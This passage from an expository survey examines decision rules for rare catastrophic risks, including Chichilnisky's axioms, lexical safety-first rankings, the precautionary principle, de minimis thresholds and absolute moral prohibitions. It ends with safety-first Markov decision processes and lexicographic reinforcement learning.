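A ranking is insensitive to frequent events if, in the same way, it ignores changes to events whose probability may be very large. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* proposes three axioms:

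- The value of a lottery is a linear and continuous function of the utilities it gives in each state.
- The ranking is sensitive to rare events.
- The ranking is sensitive to frequent events.

Expected utility satisfies the first and third axioms, but it violates the second if utility is bounded. Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, traces this to an axiom that Arrow called monotone continuity. Take a sequence of events, each contained in the one before, with no state common to all of them. Monotone continuity requires that a strict preference survive any change to the outcomes in one of these events, provided the event is far enough along the sequence. Chichilnisky proves that a ranking satisfies this axiom exactly when it is insensitive to rare events, and drops the axiom.

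The first axiom still requires continuity, but with a stricter definition of "close". Under monotone continuity, two lotteries are close if they differ only in an unlikely event. For Chichilnisky, they are close only if they give nearly the same utility in every state, apart from states that together have probability zero. Swallowing a pill that has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing you is therefore not close to swallowing a harmless one.

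### A measure with all its weight in the tail

A ranking that satisfies the three axioms must have the form

V(x) = θE[u(x)] + (1 − θ)Φ(u(x)),

where θ is a weight strictly between 0 and 1. The first term contains ordinary expected utility. The second, Φ, is an average under what mathematicians call a purely finitely additive measure.

Suppose the possible storms are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on in order of severity, and storm s has probability 2⁻ˢ. Ordinary probability is countably additive, meaning that we can add up the probabilities of infinitely many separate events. Here 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A finitely additive measure has to add up only when there are finitely many events. It can therefore give every finite collection of storms a weight of 0 and still give the collection of all storms a weight of 1. Whichever storm we pick, the storms more severe than it then have a total weight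 of 1.

An average under this measure ignores what happens in the first thousand storms, or the first billion. If the utilities settle down to a limit as the storms get worse, the average is that limit:

V(x) = θ Σ 2⁻ˢu(x(s)) + (1 − θ) lim u(x(s)).

(If they never settle down, the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that we can extend the limit to cover them, but there is no unique way to do so.)

Suppose θ is 0.95. A cheap dam has utility 1 in storms 1 to 20 and collapses in every worse storm, with utility −9. A strong dam has utility 0.9 in every storm. The cheap dam collapses with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so its expected utility is 0.99999, higher than the strong dam's. Under Chichilnisky's criterion, the cheap dam's value is only about 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so the strong dam ranks higher. The strong dam still ranks higher if the cheap dam holds up to storm 1,000, although the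 chance of collapse is then only about 10⁻³⁰¹.

Another dam might collapse only in storm 20, because waves of that size shake it apart. Storm 20 also has probability 2⁻²⁰, so this dam gives the same outcomes with the same probabilities as the first cheap dam. But its utility in very severe storms is 1, so the second term adds 0.05 and the dam is worth almost 1. The criterion gives extra weight to a collapse in the tail of the storms but not to an equally likely collapse elsewhere.

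So the criterion doesn't rank lotteries in the sense of probability distributions over outcomes. It also requires an infinite set of states. If there are finitely many states and each has a positive probability, no event is rarer than the least likely state, and every ranking is trivially insensitive to rare events. A patient whose operation has a few possible results has to invent a finer set of states before she can use the criterion, and the value of the operation depends on which set she invents.

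Blasco and Chichilnisky do this for the pill experiment. They spread the pills along a line, put the lethal one at the start, and choose a measure whose weight lies arbitrarily close to the starting point. The second term then gives the result of dying, however many harmless pills there are. With a life worth $3 million and a prize of $220,000, the value of accepting approaches θ × $3,000,000 + $220,000 as the risk shrinks to zero. If θ is below about 0.93, this limit is less than $3 million, and the person refuses however small the risk is. With a larger θ, the person accepts once the risk is small enough.

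If the lethal pill were at the other end of the line, the second term would be the utility of surviving with the prize, and the person would accept. We could avoid this by requiring the second term to equal the utility of the catastrophe wherever the pill is. But then it is the utility of the worst outcome, and the criterion becomes one of Gilboa's combinations of expected utility and the worst case.

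### Does expected utility neglect rare catastrophes?

*An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* concludes that cost-benefit analysis based on expected utility underestimates small-probability events and is biased against projects that prevent catastrophes. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because the threshold ε depends on the bound on utility. In the proof, ε is δ/6K, where δ is the difference in expected utility between the two lotteries and K here is the largest absolute value utility can take.

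Suppose a safe option is worth 0 and a risky one is worth 1, except for a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe with utility −2 billion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 2, so the risky option is worth about −1 and the planner refuses it. The threshold in the proof is about 0.08 in a billion, well below the actual risk of 1 in a billion, so the theorem doesn't justify ignoring the catastrophe. For any fixed positive probability of catastrophe, a large enough finite penalty makes the planner refuse the risky option.

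The theorem also depends on bounded utility, as Chichilnisky acknowledges. If utility has no lower bound, then for any positive probability there is an outcome bad enough to reverse a given preference, so expected utility is sensitive to rare events by Chichilnisky's definition. However, unbounded utility leads to the St Petersburg problem.

Expected utility with a finite penalty can't represent refusing a lottery at every positive probability of the unsafe outcome, and Chichilnisky's criterion differs on this point. But her practical examples mostly concern how bad a loss is. She points out that losing all irrigation water and all agricultural produce in the United States would reduce measured output by at most 2.5%. That is a reason not to measure the loss by its share of output, a measure that would be just as misleading if the loss were certain.

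Another of her examples is Con Edison, New York's electricity company, which wants to maximise expected output and minimise the chance of a blackout. She says such a criterion satisfies the new axioms. But if the company combines the two aims by subtracting a fixed multiple of the chance of a blackout from expected output, it is using Markowitz's formula, E(W) + cF(s). This formula is expected utility with a penalty, which the axioms were meant to exclude.

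### Asteroids and climate change

The most concrete application of Chichilnisky's criterion compares asteroid impacts with global warming. Each year, there is a one in 100 million chance that an asteroid strikes and permanently destroys world output of $120 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the expected loss is about $1 billion. In the milder of two warming scenarios, damage grows over a century to 1% of output and stays there. The present cost of that damage is about $13 trillion, roughly 10,000 times the expected loss from the asteroid.

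Chichilnisky thinks that giving human extinction such a low priority goes against common sense. The comparison therefore adds a second term for extinction, which values each person now alive at the low price that people put on very small risks of death, and gives the total a weight of 1 in 100,000. With this term included, spending on asteroid defence should increase about sixtyfold.

That figure comes almost entirely from the weight, which Chichilnisky offers only as an illustration. The ordinary expected loss is small enough to ignore, so the recommended spending is proportional to the weight. With a weight of 1 in a million, spending should rise sixfold, and with a weight of 1 in 6 million it should not change. The frequency of impacts makes almost no difference, so an asteroid that strikes once in 100 billion years would justify nearly the same budget.

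A finite penalty could also raise the priority of asteroids. The expected loss is low partly because it counts lost output but not the value of the lives lost. A planner who thinks extinction is 1,000 times worse than the lost output should multiply the expected loss by 1,000, but should still spend less on rarer asteroids.

The comparison also assumes that warming can't cause extinction. If the planner allows even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it could, the extinction term applies equally to both threats. The threats then differ only in their ordinary expected losses, which again make warming about 10,000 times more important.

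## Using a strict priority when every option carries some risk

The two-number ranking compares chances of death first and uses the patient's other preferences only to break exact ties. Such ties are rare, so the utilities she worked out for her knee seldom affect the choice. Suppose her risk of dying in the next month is 2 in a million if she rests at home, and the walk to physiotherapy adds one in a billion. Physiotherapy then ranks lower, so she has to stay at home, however much the treatment would help her knee. If the exercise instead lowered her risk by one in a billion, she would have to go, even if it did her knee no good.

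Someone who gives strict priority to avoiding an unsafe outcome will rarely find an option with no risk of it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost anything that could happen has some probability on a person's evidence. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives an example in which a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a 1-in-10-million chance of killing someone. If a death has utility (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), the drive has expected utility (−0.0000001, 0) and staying at home has (0, −1). Staying at home ranks higher because the first number takes priority, and it would still rank higher if a billion friends had headaches.

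Exact ties can still occur. For example, the patient may have no evidence that one of two knee braces is more dangerous than the other. But a single report of someone tripping over one of them breaks the tie, and comfort then no longer affects the choice.

### The precautionary principle

Governments face the same difficulty when they apply the precautionary principle. Under the version in the United Nations' Rio Declaration, a government that faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing cost-effective prevention. This wording leaves open how to compare options.

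The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a precise rule in 2021. Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* describes it as the two-number ranking with the probability of catastrophe first and ordinary costs and benefits second, except that the second number can also distinguish between catastrophes.

Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, extended the rule to cases with several possible catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad and can happen together, the government minimises their expected number. For what they call terminal catastrophes, after which nothing else matters, it minimises the probability that one happens. The two aims can conflict. One dam design might have a 1% chance of flooding two towns at once, and another a 1.5% chance of flooding one. The second has the lower expected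 number of flooded towns, 0.015 compared with 0.02, but the first is less likely to flood any town.

### The charge of incoherence

Bartha and DesRoches were responding to the charge that no version of the precautionary principle can serve as a coherent decision rule. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) disputed his argument, but Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019) proved further impossibility results for two formulations of the principle.

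Stefánsson's argument relies on a condition called Weak Archimedes. It requires that a better chance of a good safe outcome, relative to a worse safe outcome, can make up for at least some non-negligible increase in the chance of catastrophe. The conflict with precaution can be illustrated with a regulator who has to approve or reject ten chemicals:

1. A regulator who rejects every increase in the chance of catastrophe violates Weak Archimedes immediately. To satisfy it, the regulator has to allow some increases and reject only larger ones.
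2. Suppose the regulator allows an increase of 0.1 percentage points if the benefits are large enough, but never allows an increase of a full point.
3. Each chemical adds 0.1 points of risk and brings large enough benefits, and the chemicals don't interact. Approving each further chemical is therefore an improvement, and by transitivity approving all ten is better than approving none.
4. Together, however, the ten chemicals add a full point, so approving none is better than approving all ten.

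The regulator can give up transitivity, or accept that the right decision depends on whether it considers the chemicals one at a time or as a set. If it accepts this dependence, as Stefánsson points out, it can't apply the principle safely without remembering every past decision and foreseeing every future one.

Bartha and DesRoches reject Weak Archimedes. Under their rule, no benefit makes up for any increase in the chance of catastrophe, so the regulator rejects the first chemical and the series never starts. The rule is coherent because it violates only continuity. But it avoids the contradiction by giving a one-in-a-billion increase the same absolute priority as a one-in-ten increase, which originally made the rule look unusable.

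Bartha and DesRoches defend their rule mainly as an accurate model of how people reason about precaution in actual cases, but they also argue that it is practical, because governments sometimes have to act when nobody knows the probabilities and utilities well enough to calculate expected utilities. Steel and Bartha add that the rule may be a good enough approximation even if it isn't quite right in theory. This is plausible when the options differ substantially in risk, because a large finite penalty then gives the same ranking. It is much less plausible for the patient who stays at home to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. Physiotherapy would improve her knee by 0.4, so a finite penalty would lead to the same choice only if it were above about 400 million.

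### Stefánsson's trilemma

Even if the rule is coherent, it requires a line between catastrophes and other outcomes. Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to lock down the economy early in a pandemic. The government counts x patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. All its health experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most x − 1, and it is about to accept this for the sake of the economy. Then another expert, whom everyone considers the least reliable, predicts x. Because this expert might be right, under the rule no economic gain can now justify avoiding a lockdown.

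A defender might set x just above the number of patients that hospitals can treat. Stefánsson replies that exceeding capacity by one patient leaves only one patient without care. That is a tragedy for the patient, but it can hardly justify such a drastic change in policy.

If the line between catastrophes and other outcomes is vague, the government's preferences can form a cycle. In a series of policies where each adds one patient and enough economic gain to make up for it, each policy seems better than the one before. But the last policy clearly leads to a catastrophe and the first clearly doesn't, so the strict priority ranks the first above the last.

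Somewhere in the series, it may be indeterminate whether the next policy is better than the one before it. If the government is then permitted to choose either, it could still move through the series and return to the policy it started with. If it is permitted to choose neither, it has no permissible option, which Stefánsson calls paralysis.

The paralysis is the least convincing part of the trilemma because, as Stefánsson acknowledges in a footnote, a gap in a ranking doesn't usually make both options impermissible. A government could also avoid the circle by remembering where it started and refusing to complete it. Stefánsson rejects this, arguing that a ranking of public policies should depend on the policies and not on what the government chose earlier.

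### Errors in estimated risks

The examples so far assume that people know the risks exactly. Suppose two operations have true death rates of 0.10% and 0.11%, and surgeons have performed each on 10,000 patients. We expect about 10 deaths from the first and 11 from the second. By chance, the safer operation will have the higher recorded death rate about 37% of the time. In those cases, a patient who ranks the operations by their recorded rates will choose the more dangerous one, even if it is also worse for her knee.

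More data would help, but each operation would need about 840,000 patients for the true difference to be twice its standard error. If the difference were one in a billion, each would need about 8 quadrillion patients.

Errors in estimating risk do less harm under a finite penalty than under a strict priority. With a penalty of −999, overestimating the risk of a cure by 0.01 percentage points lowers its utility by 0.1, which changes the patient's choice only if the options were already within 0.1 of each other in utility. Under a strict priority, an error of any size can reverse a choice between options with similar risks, no matter how much they differ otherwise.

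The strict priority does have one advantage here. The patient only needs to know which option is riskier, not how much riskier it is or how bad death is. The riskier option is often easy to identify. For example, major surgery is clearly more dangerous than a knee brace.

### Treating nearby risks as tied

The obvious repair is to treat two risks as tied when they are too close to tell apart. Suppose the patient ignores differences of 0.1 percentage points or less and has three options:

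| Option | Risk of death | Utility if she survives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10% | 0.4 |
| B | 0.18% | 0.6 |
| C | 0.26% | 0.8 |

A and B differ in risk by 0.08 points, so she treats them as tied and chooses B for its better result. B and C also differ by 0.08 points, so she prefers C to B for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.16 points, so she prefers A because it is safer. Her preferences form a cycle, which leaves her open to a money pump.

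Allowing for error in the estimates produces the same cycle. If each estimate could be off by 0.05 percentage points either way, the range for A is 0.05% to 0.15%, for B 0.13% to 0.23% and for C 0.21% to 0.31%. The ranges for A and B overlap, as do those for B and C, but A is definitely safer than C. The patient can say she is unable to rank the risks of A and B, but the cycle returns if she then treats them as tied and uses the second number to choose between them.

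Rounding the risks to the nearest 0.1 percentage point avoids the cycle. They become 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, and A ranks first. However, she then has to treat 0.149% and 0.151% as different, and 0.151% and 0.249% as equal.

Another method is for her to keep only the options whose risk is within 0.1 points of the lowest available, then choose the one with the best result. From A, B and C, she would keep A and B and choose B. But if A became unavailable, B would be the safest and C would be within 0.1 points of it, so she would switch from B to C even though she wouldn't have chosen A anyway.

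In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, researchers use a similar allowance, called slack, to rank several goals by priority. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that one such method provably reaches the desired policy if the slack is chosen suitably, but that this slack is generally too small to accommodate users' preferences.

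### Ignoring small risks

The patient could instead ignore any risk below a fixed threshold, often called a *de minimis* threshold. With a threshold of 1%, she treats all smaller risks as equal and ranks those options by their results. She still ranks options with larger risks from lowest risk to highest. This rule resembles a risk limit, but it also ranks the options when all of them exceed the limit. The ranking is also transitive, because she compares every option with the same fixed number.

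The trouble starts when she combines acts. Two operations, each with an independent 0.7% risk of death, both fall below the threshold. Having both carries a risk of

1 − 0.993² ≈ 1.4%,

which is above it. She may ignore the risk when she considers each operation separately but not when she considers them as one treatment.

Dividing up outcomes causes a similar problem within a single act. In one of Smith's examples, a pile of 10 million pills contains ten poisoned pills, and the rest are painkillers. The threshold is 1 in 5 million, so the 1 in a million chance of picking a poisoned pill is too high to ignore. But if picking each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of only 1 in 10 million, so we can ignore them all. If we also count each painkiller separately, every outcome falls below the threshold, leaving no outcomes to use in the calculation.

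Chad Lee-Stronach suggested ignoring an outcome only if it is very unlikely compared with the most likely outcome. At least one outcome then always remains, but which ones we can ignore still depends on how we divide them up. If we count every pill as a separate outcome, we can't ignore any of them, because they are all equally likely. But if we group the painkillers into one outcome and still count each poisoned pill separately, we can ignore every poisoned pill.

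It is simpler for the patient to add up the risks from all the ways a treatment could kill her before applying the threshold. This resolves the pill example but doesn't help with two separate operations.

She also has to keep track of the risks she ignores. Suppose an operation succeeds 99% of the time, causes a serious complication 0.99% of the time and kills 0.01% of patients, and a patient's family ignores risks below 0.1%. If they then learn that the operation didn't succeed, the chance that the patient has died rises to 1%. They can work this out only if they kept the original probabilities. Smith uses the same figures to argue that small risks should stay in the model and that the threshold should be applied only when making a decision.

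### Ignoring abnormal outcomes

Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes because they are abnormal rather than improbable. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver would need one, such as failed brakes, but picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would not. By this standard, someone may ignore the risk of a fatal crash on the way to the pharmacy but not the risk of taking the lethal pill in Chanel and Chichilnisky's experiment, although the crash is a hundred times as likely.

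Dividing an outcome into parts doesn't make the parts more abnormal than the whole. Smith imagines someone who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine facility and has an 80% chance of infection. The average chance of infection in any one second is only about 1 in 4,500, but infection in that second would need no more explanation than infection at some point during the hour, so the person can't ignore either possibility.

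For the same reason, small risks that we may ignore never add up to a risk that we must consider. In Smith's theory, "X or Y" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. If a fatal crash on one trip is too abnormal to consider, then the possibility of at least one fatal crash in 100 million similar trips is also too abnormal to consider, even though we would expect about ten. Ignoring this risk may be tolerable for a person going to the pharmacy, but a transport planner can't reason this way.

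Stefánsson objects that a precise cut-off for abnormality has the same problem as a precise cut-off for probability. Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson have raised three further objections, and Smith replies to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

### Reserving the priority for clear catastrophes

A planner might give absolute priority only to avoiding human extinction and assign finite penalties to all other harms, including floods and epidemics. This avoids most of the difficulty of drawing a line between catastrophes and other outcomes. Stefánsson grants, at least for the sake of argument, that extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction. Limiting the priority to extinction also makes it irrelevant to many everyday decisions, provided that the planner can treat the options' effects on extinction risk as exactly equal.

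But extinction still has some probability. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, first ran the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. CERN's safety review concluded that there was no danger, because nature had already produced similar collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead but could not have been absolutely certain that the critics were wrong. Under a strict priority, the slightest doubt would have stopped the experiment, whatever its benefits.

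One reply is that abandoning the experiment might also have carried some risk of extinction, for instance by delaying useful discoveries. CERN would then have had to choose the option with the lower risk by comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody could estimate, and the scientific value of the experiment would still not have affected the choice.

Adding a threshold doesn't solve this. If CERN's estimate were just below the threshold, one more dissenting professor could push it above, and the experiment would go from acceptable to unacceptable, however large its benefit. A vague threshold allows a series of small increases in risk, each with a larger benefit, which together lead back into a cycle.

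### Absolute moral prohibitions

Moral philosophers have discussed the same problem about acts that are always wrong, such as knowingly punishing an innocent person. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, traces the debate back to Robert Nozick in 1974. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith drew attention to it in 2006 by asking what such absolute prohibitions imply when we don't know whether an act falls under them.

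In one of their examples, which Huemer recounts, a skier threatens several people's lives. Someone could save them by killing the skier but doesn't know whether the threat is intentional. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid the killing if it is unintentional. (Huemer notes that many absolutists would disagree.)

Huemer considers three ways to extend a prohibition to uncertain cases. If any chance of punishing an innocent person is too high, courts can never convict anyone. If only certainty counts, the prohibition never applies. The third option, a probability threshold, conflicts with a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The principle is that if one act is right whether or not we do a second, and the second is right whether or not we do the first, then doing both is right. A threshold violates this principle in the case of the two 0.7% operations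 if the patient has good enough reasons for each.

An absolutist could apply the threshold to everything a court system does. Suppose the threshold is 1% and juries convict only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 100,000, a thousand times smaller. After a million convictions at that level, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person is above 99.99%, so the threshold forbids the whole system. If each juror instead counts only their own verdicts, the standard of proof for a defendant depends on who is on the jury and how often they have served before.

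Applying the threshold to each potential victim separately avoids this result, since no single defendant faces a high risk of wrongful punishment. But Huemer shows that this can make a massacre preferable to a small risk of killing one innocent person. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a soldier can end a just war in one of two ways. The soldier can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Only shooting the man exceeds the threshold, because each inhabitant of the cities has just a 10% chance of dying.

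Restricting the prohibition to intentional harm doesn't help much either. People can be mistaken about their own intentions, and even someone who knows their intentions may be unsure whether the person they intend to harm is innocent.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, identifies the assumption behind many of these failures. A satisfactory theory should meet four conditions:

- It gives a verdict on every act.
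- It permits some risky acts.
- It absolutely forbids some acts that are not certain to violate the prohibition.
- It gives the same verdict on morally equivalent acts, whether we describe them one at a time or together.

Lee-Stronach proves that no theory can meet all four if it judges an act only by its own possible results and their probabilities. The proof doesn't cover every theory that compares the act with the alternatives. The two-number rule makes this comparison and always permits the option with the lowest risk, so it never leads to paralysis when the line is sharp. But a one-in-a-billion difference in risk still decides the choice, so a rule can fall outside the proof and still be unusable.

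### A bounded scale for lesser harms

Many absolutists want to say that enough good can justify a small risk of violating a duty, but that no amount can justify a large one. Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* why this is hard to model. If some amount of good outweighs a small risk, it seems that a larger amount should outweigh a larger risk.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can answer their critics using ordinary expected utility. One way is to count each additional minor harm for less than the last. In Smith's illustration, one headache has utility −1, two have −1.5, three have −1.75 and so on towards −2, while a death has −2. No number of headaches is as bad as a death. With these numbers, it would be acceptable to take an almost 50% risk of death to prevent a single headache, but a larger penalty for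 death avoids that.

Suppose the combined utility of any number of headaches never falls below −1, and a death has utility −100. A drive with a 0.5% risk of death lowers expected utility by 0.5, so preventing enough headaches can justify it. At a 1% risk the loss is 1, and no number of prevented headaches can justify the drive. The good needed to justify the drive rises steadily with the risk, so there is no sudden jump at 1%.

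Small risks also add up correctly. If two drives each carry a 0.7% risk, the risks together lower expected utility by about 1.4, while the drives' combined benefit must be less than 1. The two drives can't each be worth making whether or not the other is made, so there is no conflict with Huemer's principle.

Smith objects that this method values people's wellbeing unequally, since the thousandth person's headache counts for much less than the first person's even though it hurts just as much. The absolutist also has to accept continuity, because a death now has a finite penalty. A small enough risk of death is therefore worth taking to prevent even one headache, although no number of headaches outweighs a certain death.

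## Extending the ranking to sequences of decisions

The patient makes several choices during her treatment. She may try physiotherapy for three months, have an operation if her knee doesn't improve, and then decide how much to exercise. A reservoir operator likewise decides every year how full to keep the reservoir.

Choosing the safest option at each step can increase the total risk. Suppose an operation now has a 0.1% risk of death, while waiting has no risk this month but a 0.5% risk later. A patient who puts safety first should have the operation now.

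In principle, she could list every complete plan, treat each as a single lottery and use the two-number ranking as before. But a plan has to specify what she will do after every possible result, so with two treatments to choose from and two possible results each month, there are about 10³⁰⁸ plans for ten months. She needs a way to calculate the value of a plan one step at a time.

### Markov decision processes and memorylessness

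The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state, such as a stiff knee or a healthy one. The decision-maker chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each step also brings a numerical reward. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ that reduces the weight of each reward for every step of delay. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

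Shakerinava and colleagues start from preferences and derive the rewards. In their framework an outcome is a whole sequence of events, and e·τ stands for the event e followed by τ, which can be a sequence or a lottery over sequences. They add one axiom, memorylessness. It requires every event e to do one of two things:

- e leaves preferences about the future unchanged, so that e·p ≿ e·q if and only if p ≿ q;
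- e ends the process, so that e·p ≈ e·q for all p and q.

The axiom requires, for example, that a month of physiotherapy not change how the patient ranks the treatments that could follow it. This is less plausible for some other events, such as the birth of a child. If the birth would make her more cautious about operations, her preferences violate the axiom.

When all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold for lotteries over sequences, memorylessness implies that

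u(e·τ) = r(e) + γ(e)u(τ),

as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh showed in 2022. If e leaves her ranking of the future unchanged, then u(e·τ) and u(τ) are two linear utilities for the same ranking, so they can differ only in their zero and unit. The change of zero is the reward r(e), and the change of unit is the discount factor γ(e).

This discount factor can vary between events and can exceed 1. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already derived a factor that depends on the state and the action. Two earlier derivations kept it at or below 1 only by assuming that utility is bounded over all possible streams of outcomes.

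If the patient uses a finite penalty for death, the formula discounts that penalty too. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 999 ten steps from now counts as about 348 today, so she accepts risks in the distant future that she would refuse this month.

### The two-number recursion

Now suppose that she puts safety first, and that her preferences over sequences satisfy memorylessness as well as the conditions of the single-choice theorem. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when a two-number utility represents it and satisfies

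u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ))

for every event e that doesn't end the process. An unsafe event ends the process with utility (−1, 0), and a safe event that ends it has utility (0, r(e)).

Suppose that e brings a reward of 5, γ(e) is 0.9 and what follows has utility (−0.1, 9). The first number stays at −0.1, because e adds no risk of its own. The second is 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 12.6, so

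u(e·τ) = (−0.1, 12.6).

The first 0.9 in that sum is the chance of safety, and the second is the discount factor. As in the single-choice theorem, the second number is the chance of safety multiplied by the expected utility given safety. If no catastrophe happens, τ is worth 9/0.9 = 10 and the whole sequence is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Multiplying 14 by the chance of safety, 0.9, gives 12.6 again.

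The reward of 5 therefore counts only if the process stays safe afterwards. If a catastrophe is certain to follow, u(τ) = (−1, 0) and the formula gives

(−1, 0 × 5 + 0.9 × 0) = (−1, 0).

A catastrophe cancels all the rewards earned before it, so forty good years that end in a catastrophe have the same utility as a catastrophe tomorrow.

This follows from treating all unsafe outcomes as equally bad. Since e leaves the ranking of the future unchanged, u(e·τ) must be one of the permitted rescalings of u(τ):

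(au₁ + b₁, cu₁ + du₂ + b₂), with a and d positive.

1. The first number of any definite sequence is either 0 (safe) or −1 (unsafe). After e, a safe future must still have a higher first number than an unsafe one, so the two must again be 0 and −1. This requires b₁ = 0 and a = 1.
2. If nothing follows e, the second number is b₂, so b₂ is the reward r(e).
3. If a catastrophe follows e, the second number is −c + r(e). It has to be 0, because every unsafe sequence has utility (−1, 0). Hence c = r(e).

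Writing γ(e) for d gives the recursion.

If the patient thinks a catastrophe after forty good years is better than one tomorrow, she can drop the assumption that all unsafe sequences are equally bad. A more general theorem by Shakerinava and colleagues does not assume Safety First and allows c = 0. The second number is then r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ), which is 13.1 for the same e and τ. The ranking still gives strict priority to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, but between two policies with the same chance, she can prefer the one that brings more rewards before the catastrophe.

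### One best policy from every starting state

Shakerinava and colleagues also show that much of the ordinary theory of optimal policies still holds without continuity. In a process with finitely many states and actions, we can calculate the best pair of numbers achievable after taking each action in each state. A policy is best from every starting state if and only if it is greedy, meaning it always takes an action with the best pair. At least one such policy never randomises and always takes the same action in a given state.

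The proof removes every action that lowers the first of the two numbers, then finds the policy with the best second number among those that use only the remaining actions.

In the preprint, however, the theorem assumes that every discount factor is below 1, including the factor on the first number. The recursion requires that factor to be exactly 1 (step 1 above), so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the two-number case. The published version's abstract claims only that optimal policies "retain many desirable properties" and doesn't mention discounting.

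Discounting the first number would not be an acceptable fix, because the ranking would no longer minimise the chance of catastrophe. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a 20% chance of catastrophe ten steps from now counts as 0.07, so a policy that carries it would rank above one with a 10% chance today.

We can prove the result without discounting safety. Let m(s) be the lowest achievable chance of ever reaching the unsafe outcome from state s. Call an action safest in s if the expected value of m in the next state equals m(s). Consider any policy that takes only safest actions.

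1. The expected value of m never changes from one step to the next, so after n steps it is still m(s).
2. m is 1 if the catastrophe has already happened and at least 0 otherwise. The chance of a catastrophe within n steps is therefore at most m(s).
3. This holds for every n, so the chance of ever having a catastrophe is also at most m(s). No policy can do better than m(s), so this policy achieves the minimum.

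All policies of this kind have the same chance of catastrophe from any given state, so the factor 1 + u₁(τ) in the recursion depends only on the next state s′ and equals 1 − m(s′). This leaves an ordinary decision process with rewards (1 − m(s′))r(e), and the standard theorem applies as long as the discount on the second number is below 1.

The argument works only when the goal is to avoid an outcome. Suppose instead that the patient wants to maximise her chance of ever recovering, and an operation will be available every month with the same chance of success. Postponing it for a month doesn't reduce her best chance, so postponing looks optimal every month, but if she always postpones, she never recovers.

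### When catastrophe is certain in the long run

The two-number ranking can also fail to distinguish between policies. Suppose a reservoir will operate forever and its chance of collapse can never be reduced below one in a million a year. It will then eventually collapse with probability 1 under every policy, so every policy has utility (−1, 0). A policy with a 50% risk of collapse each year ranks equal to one that keeps the risk at one in a million. The rewards can't separate the two policies, because the collapse cancels them all.

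The operator can avoid this by setting an end date for the process. If the reservoir will close after 50 years, an annual risk of one in a million adds up to about 0.005%, and an annual risk of two in a million to about 0.01%, so the two risks can be ranked differently. But a shorter horizon leaves out more of the later risk, and the axioms don't determine how far ahead to look.

### The contrast with risk limits

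In a constrained Markov decision process, the decision-maker maximises expected reward while keeping some other total, such as the chance of catastrophe, within a limit. The best policy may then have to randomise, and it may depend on where the process started.

Suppose the operator's limit on the chance of collapse is 1%. In a wet season the operator can fill the reservoir, which brings more water but has a 1.5% risk of collapse, or keep it low, which has no risk. If the process lasts for a single wet season, the best policy is to fill the reservoir with probability 2/3, since that uses the whole 1%.

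Now suppose the process starts in a dry season, and a wet one follows half the time. Filling the reservoir in every wet season has a total risk of only 0.75%, so the operator can do it without randomising. The right choice in the same wet season therefore depends on what came before it. The operator has to know how much of the limit was available at the start, and has to count seasons that could have happened but didn't.

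Neither problem arises with the two-number ranking. If collapse is the unsafe outcome, the operator keeps the reservoir low in both cases. Past risks that did no harm no longer matter, so the operator doesn't need to remember them. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that constrained processes violate both independence and continuity, while the two-number ranking violates only continuity.

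A risk limit of zero gives the same result as the two-number ranking whenever some policy is completely safe. If every policy carries some risk, none meets that limit, but the two-number ranking still puts the safest policy first.

### Learning the best policy

These results assume that the decision-maker knows the probabilities. In reinforcement learning they are usually unknown, and the program has to find a good policy by trial and error. In 1998, Gábor and colleagues proposed a method for rewards with a strict order of priority, but did not prove that it reaches the best policy. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives proofs for two broader families of methods.

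One family of methods estimates each action's long-run value separately for each reward. In every state, the program discards actions whose estimated safety is more than a small tolerance below the best, then chooses the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. With this tolerance, nearly equal safety estimates count as ties.

The other family of methods adjusts the policy directly. The program improves safety first, then improves the reward more slowly while automatically adjusting a penalty for any loss of safety.

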